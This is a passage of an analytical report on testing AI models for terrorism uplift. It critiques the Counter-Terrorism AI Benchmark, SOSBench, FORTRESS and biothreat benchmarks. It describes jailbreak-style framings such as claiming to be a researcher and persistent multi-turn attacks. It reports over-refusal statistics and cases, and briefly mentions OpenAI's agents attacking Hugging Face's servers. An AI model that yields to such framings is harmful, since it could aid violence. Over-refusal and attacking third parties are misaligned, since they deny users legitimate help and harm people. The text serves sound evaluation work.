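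He models the proposed body on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in one industry pool warnings about security threats. Platforms, AI developers and governments would submit reports, and analysts would validate them and send the results to developers and to government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He suggests housing it in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a technology industry group that already shares digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Fingerprints can identify only copies of known files, not new conversations on the same subject, so the group would need to share descriptions of how people misuse models.

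Heath also wants regular exercises in which specialists try to get models to help with terrorism, and permanent staff for this work in government institutes. Some results would be published, and sensitive ones would be kept private. Hadley asks for a network that would give experts on terrorism and other harms the training and tools to evaluate models themselves, using common standards. The proposals complement each other, because an investigator's warning is of little use if the people who receive it don't know how to turn it into a test.

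Validation is the most important step in Heath's proposal. An analyst handling Red Fort should record that the questions alleged by prosecutors were about rockets, that the attack used a car bomb, and that the OECD's claim of a direct contribution comes from an AI-generated summary. Each report should give the date and model version if investigators know them, the stage of planning, and whether anyone has seen the model's replies. It should also separate allegations from court findings, and analysts should update it after an acquittal. They can do all of this without circulating instructions for making weapons.

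Testers also need this information quickly. If Juelich's interviewees left Boko Haram by the end of 2024, at least 18 months passed between their last use of a chatbot and her report. That is quick for fieldwork but slow for a developer who releases several models a year. A bill before the US Congress would require annual assessments of the terrorism risk from generative AI for six years, but Heath notes that it would place no duties on developers. An annual report might help legislators see a trend, but a tester preparing for next month's release would need the individual cases much sooner, and prosecutors will often be unable to share them before trial.

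## The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps the larger of the two incident lists, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026 and a much bigger second edition on 9 October. The benchmark is the most direct attempt so far to turn knowledge of terrorist cases into test questions for models. Its results are good evidence that many models answer requests they should refuse, but much weaker evidence that the answers would help anyone carry out an attack. The test questions are also less closely connected to real cases than the publicity suggests.

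Hadley said at the launch that no earlier benchmark had focused on terrorism, though developers had given the subject some attention. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, points out that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and that Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario that testers tried. But neither company defined extremism in those reports, so outsiders can't tell whether a question about a gun or a bomb would count. An independent test that uses the same questions for every model is an improvement.

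### How the pilot worked

The team started with a taxonomy, or organised list, of 152 ways in which people could misuse AI for terrorism. It sorted them into 13 groups within four broad domains. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 types, or 17%. (Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the launch, gives the total as 151.)

For each of the 26 types, the testers wrote requests with the same technical content but three different stated purposes. The user said they wanted to cause harm, mentioned no particular harm, or claimed to be a researcher. All requests were in English. Each test in the pilot consisted of a single message, so the testers did not try again after a refusal.

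The testers sent the requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 92 from each model. Four of the models were closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service their developer controls. The other 23 were open-weight. The averages therefore mostly reflect open-weight models, some of them small, and may differ a good deal from what the typical user of a popular chatbot would see.

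The pilot had only 92 responses per model across 26 types of misuse, or three or four per type. Since the stated purpose varied three ways, the pilot probably contained only about 31 distinct requests. The result for a subject such as acquiring firearms may therefore depend on one or two questions. If a question happened to sound innocent, most of the 27 models would have answered it, and their safeguards on that subject would look weak.

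The same problem affects the overall averages. If all 2,500 responses were independent, a finding that 32% were useful to an attacker would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the outcome depended entirely on the request, the pilot would in effect have 31 observations, and the margin would be about 16 points. The true margin for other requests of the same kinds is somewhere between the two.

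### From cases to questions

Tech Against Terrorism's press release describes the prompts as "drawn from real terrorist use cases". LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that real-life terrorism cases inspired the prompts. Hadley says the testers drew them from the taxonomy.

These accounts are compatible if "use case" has its usual meaning in the software industry, a kind of task that someone uses a tool for. The press release uses the term that way elsewhere, in the statement that the pilot covered 26 of 151 use cases. Most likely, specialists who knew about terrorist incidents listed types of misuse, and testers then wrote requests to fit those types. None of the three accounts suggests that anyone gave a model a particular attacker's messages.

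The incident tracker is too small to be the taxonomy's only source. It has a little over 30 cases, so each would have had to contribute about five types of misuse that no other case did. Some types, such as autonomous operations, also describe things that attackers have rarely, if ever, been caught doing with a chatbot. The specialists must have relied heavily on their general knowledge of how terrorists work.

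That is a sensible way to write a test, and it avoids some of the dangers of copying a handful of famous cases. But the results don't establish how models respond to the questions real attackers asked. To support that claim, Tech Against Terrorism would need to record, for each request, the case behind it, what the writer changed, and which parts came from the writer's judgement. It could show these records to an auditor without publishing them.

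Such a record would also show how well the three stated purposes match real users. The version with no stated harm fits the Las Vegas bomber's plain questions best. None of the three covers a user who claims that a violent scenario is made up, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did with one of hers. Few of the attackers in the published cases seem to have told a chatbot outright that they were terrorists.

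### Refusals, warnings and usable answers

In the pilot, models fully refused 57% of requests, 15% of responses were hedged compliance, and about a third gave usable uplift. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives the last figure as 32%. The three figures add up to 104%, so the categories must overlap.

Some of the responses that gave usable uplift were hedged. Models fully refused 57% of requests and gave hedged compliance to 15%, which leaves 28%. Since 32% of responses gave usable uplift, at least 4% of all responses were both hedged and usable, and at most 15% were. Between an eighth and almost half of the usable answers therefore began with a refusal or warning, and a scoring program that checked only the first sentence would have missed them.

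By subtraction, about 11% of responses were neither full refusals nor usable. These may have been vague or partial answers, or answers that contained nothing beyond what a search would find. Counting every response short of a full refusal as help for terrorists would put the figure at 43%, which is a third too high.

The user's stated purpose made a large difference. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user announced a harmful aim and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The headline results omit the version in which the user gave no reason, which is probably the most realistic. If the testers used the three versions equally often, and "compliance" means giving usable uplift, the three rates must average 32%, so the missing rate is about 37%. If "compliance" instead means anything short of a full refusal, the missing rate would have to be about 70%. The first reading is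 probably right, because models are unlikely to have helped so much more often when users gave no reason than when they claimed to be researchers.

Two of the 27 models were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with nearly everything. Excluding them would lower the usable share from 32% to about 27%, and the rate for a stated harmful aim from 17% to roughly 11%.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about firearms acquisition, edged weapons or improvised chemical weapons. Hadley concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. This is plausible, since most people would think to test bomb-making first.

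Another explanation for the results on guns and knives is that millions of people buy these weapons lawfully. A model that answers a question about buying a gun may be treating the user as a lawful buyer, and may be right to do so in the version with no stated harm. But this explanation can't account for the whole pattern, because improvised chemical weapons have no comparable lawful market.

A separate test also found weak protection on guns. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025. According to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025), a request about privately made firearms and suppressors drew dangerous content 68% of the time. This looks close to the pilot's result that models didn't fully refuse about two-thirds of requests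 on acquiring firearms, though the agreement may be partly luck because the two groups asked about different things and scored the answers differently. Still, both found that models often answer requests about guns, which makes it less likely that one badly worded question produced the result.

### The comparison with web searches

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure whether a model's answer was better than a web search, while most tests of disposition only check whether the model answered. For each request, a program ran equivalent searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in public sources in a similar amount of time. Graders then compared this material with the model's answer and counted the difference as uplift.

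Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer on a CBRNE subject that went beyond the public material. Nine gave at least one answer that the team judged accurate and detailed enough to act on, and some of these answers were about explosives.

In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore says a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find information on bombs or 3D-printed guns without AI. Hadley concedes in the same article that a determined person will eventually find most of it, but says models change "speed, ease and comprehensiveness". Comparing models with searches over a fixed period is a reasonable way to test that, and a much better reply to the public-availability argument than pointing at an alarming chat log.

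The amount of uplift depends heavily on what "comparable period" means. A chatbot answers in seconds, whereas the Oslo attacker claimed to have spent 200 hours on study, and the period could be either of these or anything in between.

The program may also search better or worse than the beginner it stands in for. If it is better at choosing search terms and combining documents, the test sets the search baseline too high and understates what a beginner would gain from a chatbot. If it stops early or fails to recognise a useful page, the test overstates that gain. The testers could check this by asking a few dozen people to search for answers to harmless technical questions of similar difficulty, then comparing their results with the program's.

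Counting models that gave "at least one" answer beyond the baseline makes the result sound more general than it may be. Suppose each model received 20 requests on CBRNE subjects and had a 4% chance of exceeding the baseline on each. Its chance of doing so at least once would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, the same share as 15 out of 27 models. More than half the models could therefore exceed the baseline even if 96% of their answers didn't. One answer can be enough to do harm, but judging what a user is likely to get also requires knowing the share of answers that exceed the baseline.

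### What changed in October

The October edition was much larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of them. *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026), from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, divides the models into 116 standard ones, 13 adapted to particular fields and 13 with altered safeguards. These add up to 142, so the breakdown omits 20 models.

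If each request again came in three versions, the 627 questions would comprise 209 distinct requests, nearly seven times as many as in the pilot. Results for a single subject should therefore depend less on the wording of one question. The questions also covered a wide range of terrorist activity, including weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and financing, according to Entrevue's *Terrorism*.

| | July pilot | October edition |
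|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 162, of which 134 ranked |
| Questions for each model | About 92 | 627 |
| Main measure | Share of responses that gave help beyond a web search | Whether a model ever gave a complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, plus a score out of 100 |
| Main result | About a third of responses | 81 models gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice, 2 provisionally passed |
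| Help for a user who stated a harmful aim | 17% | 1.9% |
| Help for a user who claimed to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9% |

The benchmark's scoring changed more than its size. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model now fails if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scores below 90. The score reflects how consistently the model refuses, giving more weight to more severe subjects.

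The weighting lowers a model's score more for answering a severe request than a minor one. Suppose a test has 80 minor requests worth one point each and 20 severe ones worth five, for a total of 180. A model that answers ten minor requests and refuses the rest scores 170, or 94%. A model that answers ten severe requests and refuses the rest scores 130, or 72%, although it refuses just as often. This is better than a plain refusal rate, provided the weights are sensible. Weights based only on severity don't reflect how often people attempt each kind of attack, so a common gun attack could count for too little.

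The rule that one answer means failure also makes a longer test harder to pass. A model that gives a complete answer to one mass-casualty request in 500 would have about a 10% chance of failing a test with 50 such requests and about a 45% chance with 300, though it is equally dangerous in both cases. The rule makes sense for a company that wants every weakness exposed, but results from this edition can't be compared with those from a shorter or longer one.

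The rule also fails models with very different results. LBC reports that 41 models gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information. If these are the same kind of answer that counts as failure, the other 40 of the 81 failing models gave three or fewer out of 627, which is less than half of one per cent. Only two models passed, both from Anthropic. Falcon3-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models that CBS News mentions, did not pass despite scoring 99 and 97 out of 100.

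News outlets could therefore report the same results very differently. CBS News reported that three in five models failed, while The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) opened by saying that all but two of 134 gave useful information. Both statements are correct, but a reader of the second could easily think that nearly every chatbot readily helps terrorists, when the standard models gave usable answers to under 2% of requests from people who declared a terrorist aim.

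The October average of 1.9% is also hard to compare with the pilot's 17%. Some of the improvement may be real, but the October figure covers only standard models, and both the questions and the definition of a usable answer are different. The effect of claiming to be a researcher is similarly hard to compare. It rose from about 2.5 to 8.9 as a ratio but fell from 25 percentage points to 15 as a difference, so whether models appear to have become easier to mislead or safer depends on which measure is used.

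### Whether a model should believe a stated purpose

Hadley said that a model that refuses a declared terrorist but answers a declared researcher "has been made polite", not safe. He is right about the most dangerous requests. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a model should have much stronger evidence than that before it answers a request that would help someone cause mass casualties.

For less dangerous requests, the stated purpose can reasonably affect the answer. A good model would tell a sport shooter where to buy a gun but refuse someone who had just announced plans for a massacre, so some gap is desirable. To interpret the 16.9%, readers need to know how much of it came from requests that a model should refuse from any unverified user.

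The benchmark can't detect over-refusal because every request in it is supposed to be harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Scale Labs, by contrast, pairs each harmful request in its own benchmark with a harmless one on a similar topic. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, described a real case of over-refusal to CBS News. He said closed models refused to help his company investigate the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents because they mistook the investigation for an attack. He called the benchmark a welcome "signal amongst many". Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the debate because Tech Against Terrorism wants restrictions on some of the models the company hosts.

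### Grading and equal treatment

When Tech Against Terrorism announced the pilot, it did not explain whether people or a program graded the answers, or how often two graders agreed. The October edition put 627 questions to 162 models, which produces about 100,000 answers. Hadley told CBS News that his organisation could do the benchmark for $500, which is about half a cent per answer if he meant the whole edition. A person who spent 30 seconds on each answer would need around 850 hours to grade them all, so either a program did most of the grading or Hadley left out the cost of his staff.

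Using a program to grade answers is fine if specialists check a sample of its decisions. The usual check measures how much more often the two agree than they would by chance. In the pilot, models fully refused 57% of requests, so two graders who labelled answers at random in that proportion would agree on 51% of them (0.57² + 0.43²). If the program and the specialists agreed on 80%, they would be (80 − 51) / (100 − 51), or about 59%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That would be acceptable for an average but not for a rule that fails a model for one answer.

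Under that rule, even rare grading mistakes matter. If a grader wrongly marked one refusal in 1,000 as a complete answer, a model that correctly refused 300 mass-casualty requests would still have about a 26% chance of failing. Specialists could catch these mistakes with little work, because they would need to recheck only the answers that made a model fail. The companies had little time to find such mistakes themselves. Tech Against Terrorism said it sent them the findings on 8 October, the day before the report came out.

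Hadley accepts that a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift, and says that testers have to check accuracy for CBRN subjects. He includes explosives in this requirement in one place but leaves them out in another. The finding that nine models gave technically accurate answers implies that someone checked at least some of the answers, but not necessarily all of the 32% that counted as usable.

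The pilot tested different tiers of the four best-known chatbots. LBC reports that Claude scored 98 out of 100, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83, but the testers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the "lightest consumer setting" of the others. The eight-point gap between Claude and Gemini could come from the developers' safety training or from the difference between a paid and a free product. Testing the free and paid versions of all four would have separated these explanations. Until someone does this, the ranking deserves little weight, although Claude's full-refusal rate of 89% is informative about the version tested.

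Even accurate grading on equal settings would not show that a person could succeed with the answers. Tech Against Terrorism now acknowledges this in its October report, which, as quoted by CBS News, limits the test to whether a model provides the requested material, "not whether a person could act on it". This claim is narrower and more defensible than the pilot's "usable uplift". The new definition of failure, as CBS News gives it, also doesn't require the answer to be better than a web search. The October edition is best understood as a large test of how readily models provide such material.

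### Is a single message a lower bound?

Hadley describes every figure in the pilot as a lower bound, because the testers didn't try again after a refusal. He is right for a user who keeps making the same requests, since more attempts can't reduce the chance of getting at least one answer. Suppose a model helps with 17% of requests at the first attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 43% of the time. If the model always refused the same requests, the figure would stay at 17%. The true figure is probably between the two.

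Testing with a single message also leaves out the long exchanges that worry Hadley most, in which a chatbot acts as a "bomb-making coach". If most of the uplift comes from those exchanges, the benchmark will miss most of it.

But some of the headline figures are not lower bounds. The 32% gives equal weight to three stated purposes, though real users are not split equally among them. It would have been nearer 17% if every user had stated a harmful aim, or 42% if all had claimed to be researchers. According to the press release, the real-world risk is also higher because the pilot tested only 26 of 151 use cases. The untested cases add to the number of ways a model could help, but models might refuse requests about them more often. Since the testers may well have started with the subjects that worried them most, the average over the whole taxonomy could be lower than 32%.

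Longer conversations can also work against an attacker because they give the model more evidence of what the user wants and the company more chances to notice warning signs, as OpenAI did before it closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. A single-message test can't measure that protection, which is one reason Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a rival benchmark that will simulate whole conversations.

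The benchmark's lower bound on the answers a user can get is not a lower bound on uplift. A persistent user may collect more answers, some of them wrong, and then fail for lack of materials or practice. Dass thinks AI is unlikely to make acts of terror more successful, because success depends on so many things besides information. The benchmark cannot show whether he is right.

### Do case-based questions prepare for the last attack?

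A test overfits when it matches past examples so closely that it predicts new ones badly. If evaluators base all their questions on known attacks, a model might pass and still help a future attacker who asks about something else.

For weapon types, this danger seems fairly small. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, so an evaluator who prepared for these in 2016 would have covered most attacks in the following ten years. CSIS explains that terrorists tend to keep using methods that work because a new type of bomb that fails wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that groups experimented with generative AI mainly to improve things they already did.

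The exceptions could do great harm. Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, but they also warn of "Black Swan" events, rare surprises with large effects. A list of past attacks is, by definition, a poor guide to such events. Tech Against Terrorism's taxonomy has an advantage here because it includes misuse that few attackers have yet attempted. It is only loosely connected to real cases, which makes it weaker evidence about past attackers but also less likely to overfit to them.

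The kind of help people ask for probably changes faster than the weapons do. The Tumbler Ridge shooter showed a chatbot a photo of a homemade part, which was impossible when chatbots could only read text. A text-only test based on the two bombings in 2025 would have covered questions about explosives and buying materials, but it would have missed this kind of request.

Wording changes fastest of all, and developers can overfit to it as easily as testers can. Tech Against Terrorism has offered to help developers build its taxonomy into their pre-release tests. Models should become safer if developers use the taxonomy to find subjects they have neglected, such as firearms acquisition. But training a model to refuse the benchmark's particular questions will raise its score and may hardly change its behaviour with real users. Sharing the list of misuse types while keeping the questions secret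 reduces this risk.

Testers can measure both kinds of overfitting. Tech Against Terrorism could check the subjects by freezing the taxonomy and comparing it with cases that become public later. If 18 of the next 20 questions that investigators attribute to attackers fit an existing type, the taxonomy covers new cases well, but if only eight fit, it needs revision. Testers could check the wording by writing a second set of requests on the same subjects and comparing the results. A model that refuses 95% of the old requests but only 60% of the new ones has mostly learned the wording of the old test. Running the second set, at around half a cent an answer, would cost much less than paying specialists to write it.

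## Benchmarks built from regulations and expert judgement

Evaluators can build a test from the hazards that governments regulate, or ask specialists what an attacker would need to know. Unlike a test based only on past attacks, such a test can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. But regulators listed these hazards for other purposes, and most of the specialists have never planned an attack.

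The best-known early benchmark of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and has no section on explosives. The questions are deliberately harmless, so a model has no reason to refuse them and the score reflects only capability. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 70%.

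*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, while early studies of several models found no significant uplift over the internet alone. It also points out that real attackers don't get a list of answers to choose from. Two benchmarks from 2025, SOSBench and FORTRESS, use open-ended requests instead and mainly measure disposition.

### From regulated hazards to 3,000 requests

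*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is based on regulations. It contains 500 requests in each of six fields: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

The researchers first collected hazardous terms from official documents. For chemistry, they used a fire-safety standard that rates materials for emergency crews, and kept only substances with the highest rating for both flammability and instability. They looked up other names for each substance, including technical ones that most people wouldn't recognise, and put the names into templates for harmful requests. Some templates came from an older benchmark, and the researchers wrote others with real incidents in mind.

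A language model then rewrote the requests to make them more varied. The team tested each request on three small open-weight models and used a safety classifier to check the replies. If several requests about a term got no harmful reply from any of the three models, the team dropped those requests, reasoning that stronger models would either refuse them or lack the knowledge to answer. The team drew the final 3,000 requests from the rest and inspected them by hand.

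This filter keeps a request if a small model gives a reply that looks harmful, whether or not the reply is correct. The small model probably learned any correct reply from widely available text, and an incorrect reply gives no uplift. The filter is a reasonable way to find requests that a safe model should refuse, but it does not select the requests where a model would help most.

GPT-5 scores each response by deciding whether it breaks the rules. A refusal counts as safe, with or without general safety advice. Any direct help counts as a violation, even if it is only partly correct or the model presents it as educational. This rule rightly covers hedged compliance. If a model displays its reasoning, GPT-5 judges that text too.

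Members of the team labelled a sample of responses by hand and dropped those they were unsure about. GPT-5 agreed with them on 85% of the rest, compared with 64% for a program that looked for refusal phrases. GPT-5 is clearly the better judge, but it would probably have agreed with people less often on the dropped responses. Jiang and colleagues give each model's overall score a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin accounts for the limited number of requests but not for the judge's mistakes, so a gap of two or three points between models is little evidence of a real difference.

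Of the six fields in Jiang, Ma and colleagues' *SOSBench*, chemistry is the main one for explosives, since it concentrates on explosive and highly reactive materials. The project website shows that physics also touches on them, through radiological devices and other technologies linked to weapons of mass destruction. None of the six fields covers firearms. The team searched the older benchmark for templates that mentioned firearms, but replaced the weapon with the name of a hazardous substance.

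The published figures give the percentage of responses that broke the rules. The newest models in the results date from August 2025, so the figures are more useful for comparing fields than for judging today's chatbots.

| Model | Chemistry | Physics | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended reasoning | 16.6 | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 46.6 | 43.0 |
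| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 41.0 | 50.3 |
| Grok 3 | 63.8 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 84.9 |

The overall score counts drugs and bombs equally, so it can mislead someone who cares about explosives. GPT-4.1 scores worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but slightly better in both chemistry and physics. Pharmacology worsens its overall score, because 85% of its responses there broke the rules, mostly on requests about controlled drugs. GPT-5 also did worst in pharmacology, where 41.8% of its responses broke the rules.

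### Does a legal list track real danger?

Governments often regulate a substance because it has already hurt people, so an official list reflects real incidents to some extent. It can also include hazards that no attacker has used. Because the list is public, anyone can check why a request is in the test, which is an advantage over a benchmark whose subjects depend on what its writers found alarming.

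But the lists measure how a stored material behaves when it gets hot, which is what fire crews need to know. An attacker cares more about whether he can get the material, whether he can handle it without killing himself, and what he can make with it. A substance with the highest ratings may be far too unstable for most amateurs, and ordinary products with low ratings may suit them better. Requiring the top rating on both scales narrows the list further.

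A list of substances also leaves out skills. The Tumbler Ridge shooter asked why a printed gun part was failing, and the Las Vegas soldier asked how to get a phone anonymously. Neither question mentions a hazardous substance, so a test built from the chemistry list would not include questions like these.

Gun law is an even less reliable guide because it varies so much from place to place. A purchase that is routine in Texas may be a serious crime in Britain, so a test would have to state where the user lives for anyone to judge whether a helpful answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their American and international sources may not reflect standards elsewhere.

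The requests are also worded differently from those in real cases. The researchers graded 72% of them as requiring at least some specialist knowledge to understand. They are a good test of whether a model can recognise a hazard when the request contains no alarming words, but they bear little resemblance to what the Las Vegas soldier wrote, which was in simple English. Someone who can phrase a question like a chemist probably needs less help from a chatbot than he did.

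SOSBench tests models with single messages, but Jiang and colleagues also tried multi-message conversations on a random sample of 300 requests, with another model playing a persistent attacker. The violation rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 25% to 95%. In chemistry it rose from 10% to 98%, though that sample had only 50 requests. A low violation rate on single messages therefore seems to be weak evidence of how a model will respond to someone who keeps trying.

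### FORTRESS and its scoring guides

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) from expert judgement. Experienced red-teamers, who probe models for weaknesses, wrote requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, political violence and crime. Independent experts reviewed each request. Of the 500 public requests, 65 concern explosives, more than any other CBRNE subject, but only nine concern illegal weapons.

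SOSBench's requests ask for harmful material directly. The FORTRESS writers tried to get past each model's safeguards, so their benchmark measures how reliably models refuse a skilled user. They divided their efforts roughly evenly among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers, because requests refined against one company's models would make that company look worse.

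Each request has its own scoring guide of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains particular kinds of harmful content that would give a malicious user something not easily available elsewhere. Three language models answer each question, and the majority decides. The response's risk score is the percentage of "yes" answers, and a model's score is the average over all requests. On CBRNE subjects, the panel agreed with human graders 88% of the time. All three judges were also among the 26 models tested, but the majority vote limits how much any one judge could improve its own score.

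Having an expert decide in advance what would matter in each answer is better than asking a judge whether a response seems harmful. But the average score doesn't show how often a model gives a complete answer. If every guide has five questions, a model that supplies two of the five harmful items in every response scores 40, and so does a model that supplies all five in 40% of its responses and refuses the rest. An attacker would much prefer the second model, because it sometimes gives a complete answer.

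*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 tasks, 389 of them on CBRNE. It adapts the earlier scoring guides so that they no longer count a missing disclaimer or safety warning as a harm. Under a guide that did count it, a model could lower its risk score by adding a warning to the same dangerous instructions. For example, if one of five scoring questions concerned the warning, instructions with a warning would score 80 and the same instructions without one would score 100, although both would be equally useful to an attacker.

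The successor also weights each harmful item from one to three by severity. If a guide has items weighted 1, 1, 2 and 3, a response containing only the most severe item scores 3/7, or 43, instead of the 25 it would score with equal weights. Weighting by severity makes sense, but a homemade bomb could fit either the lowest or the highest tier. The lowest includes "improvised methods" and generic procedures, while the highest includes turning CBRNE materials into a weapon. An evaluator adapting the scheme for explosives should avoid giving methods a low weight just because they are crude, since attackers use crude methods most.

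FORTRESS is weakest on guns because it has only nine requests on illegal weapons, so one fully harmful response adds 11 points to a model's score. Nine requests that people wrote in the spring of 2025 can't establish that a model is safe on the subject, even if it scores as well as OpenAI's o3, which got 3.57. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark's pilot, many models, most of them open-weight, handled questions about acquiring firearms badly.

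In the original results, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, 78, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, 14. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Fortress*, adds a private set of requests and more recent models, and its lowest score is now about 8. Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning both scored between 20 and 21, too close to rank one above the other.

However, one developer's good safeguards do little to stop an attacker who is willing to try competitors' chatbots. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful response from any of the 26 models for each request, the risk score rose to 89.

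### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

Every harmful request in FORTRESS has a harmless counterpart, so the benchmark can detect a model that gets a low risk score by refusing everything. SOSBench has no harmless requests, so it would rank that model first.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model in the original results, refused 109 of the 500 harmless requests (21.8%), while DeepSeek-R1 refused three. Safer models do not always refuse this many. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning has a risk score of 25, about half of GPT-4o's 47, yet the two models refuse similar shares of harmless requests, 1.9% and 1.7%.

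Those users include demolition engineers, bomb-disposal trainers, historians and licensed gun owners. An engineer dealing with a charge that failed to go off may need much the same information as a bomber. A trainer has to explain how homemade devices work to the people who will dismantle them. Both usually have manuals and colleagues, so a refusal may delay them by only a few minutes. A gun owner at home has fewer alternatives. If a chatbot won't discuss why his rifle jams, he may guess, which is dangerous with a loaded gun. Some people will also switch to a model that refuses less and use it for everything else too.

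FORTRESS is probably better at measuring wrongful refusals of historians than of engineers. Its harmless prompts mostly ask for historical or educational information, so they are easy to tell from their harmful versions. An engineer's real question would look much more like the harmful version. A model that refuses 1.9% of the harmless prompts might therefore refuse a much larger share of demolition engineers' questions, and evaluators can find out only by collecting questions from people who do such work.

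It also matters how many of the people asking are planning attacks. Suppose a chatbot gets a million questions about guns and explosives, and 100 of them come from people planning attacks. Suppose too that the leaderboard's scores carry over to these questions, and that a risk score of 13 means a 13% chance of real help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then refuse about 192,000 more harmless questions than Claude Opus 4 and give about 12 fewer harmful answers, or about 16,000 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Those refusals might be worth it if the answer would help someone kill dozens of people, but not if the same information is in the gun's manual.

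The same trade-off applies to safety filters, which screen messages before a model answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that no filter it tested was both safe and convenient. The filter with the best balance missed 18% of harmful requests and blocked 9% of harmless ones.

### Starting from the attacker's tasks

Evaluators of explosives knowledge could borrow the method used to build the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) starts with the stages of a biological attack, from choosing a weapon to avoiding arrest, which ten biosecurity specialists divided into 117 tasks. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might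 ask while attempting each task. Including non-specialists was sensible because experts tend to forget what confuses a beginner.

The writers produced 2,991 questions. The team cut these to 1,361 by removing duplicates, unclear questions, questions about terrorism in general, and questions that were easy to answer without AI. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage, in which the researchers gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts linked to the tasks. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, checking whether each prompt could reveal uplift, and controlling quality. The aim was to avoid crediting a model for repeating what anyone could look up.

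Grouping questions by task makes the results easier to interpret. If a model answers a quarter of all questions correctly, the overall percentage doesn't show whether those answers are scattered uselessly over the whole attack or together explain one difficult task from start to finish. The list also covers more than construction, which is often the only part tested. Of the 117 tasks, 30 concern producing the agent or turning it into a weapon, while the rest cover matters such as target selection, acquisition and concealment.

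A task list should work at least as well for bombs and homemade guns as for biological weapons. Ackerman and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, nobody who writes biological benchmarks has planned a biological attack, so the writers must rely on past cases and deduction. Evaluators of explosives knowledge have far more cases, and can consult technicians who have examined devices that failed. They can add any step that recurs in case files but is missing from the list. They should probably also restrict access to the list, as the biothreat team did, because an ordered list could serve as a plan.

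The search filter transfers much less well to conventional explosives, because almost every basic fact about them is public. A strict filter would throw out nearly all the questions, including those where a model could help by picking out the right answer from conflicting sources, and keep a few advanced ones that hardly any attacker would ask. Ackerman and colleagues accept that a model would also provide uplift if it found public information much faster than a person could with a search engine.

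Whether to exclude an explosives question from the test should depend on what people can do with a search engine, not just on whether a web page has the answer. Suppose 20 people with a search engine try a harmless problem of similar difficulty. If 18 solve it within two hours, a model can add little except speed, but if only four do, questions of that kind belong in the test.

Biosecurity already has similar benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, whose writers meant its questions to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, which is much better evidence of the test's difficulty than the writers' intentions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for models that use software tools, also treats precisely specified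 human baselines as essential for judging what a new model adds.

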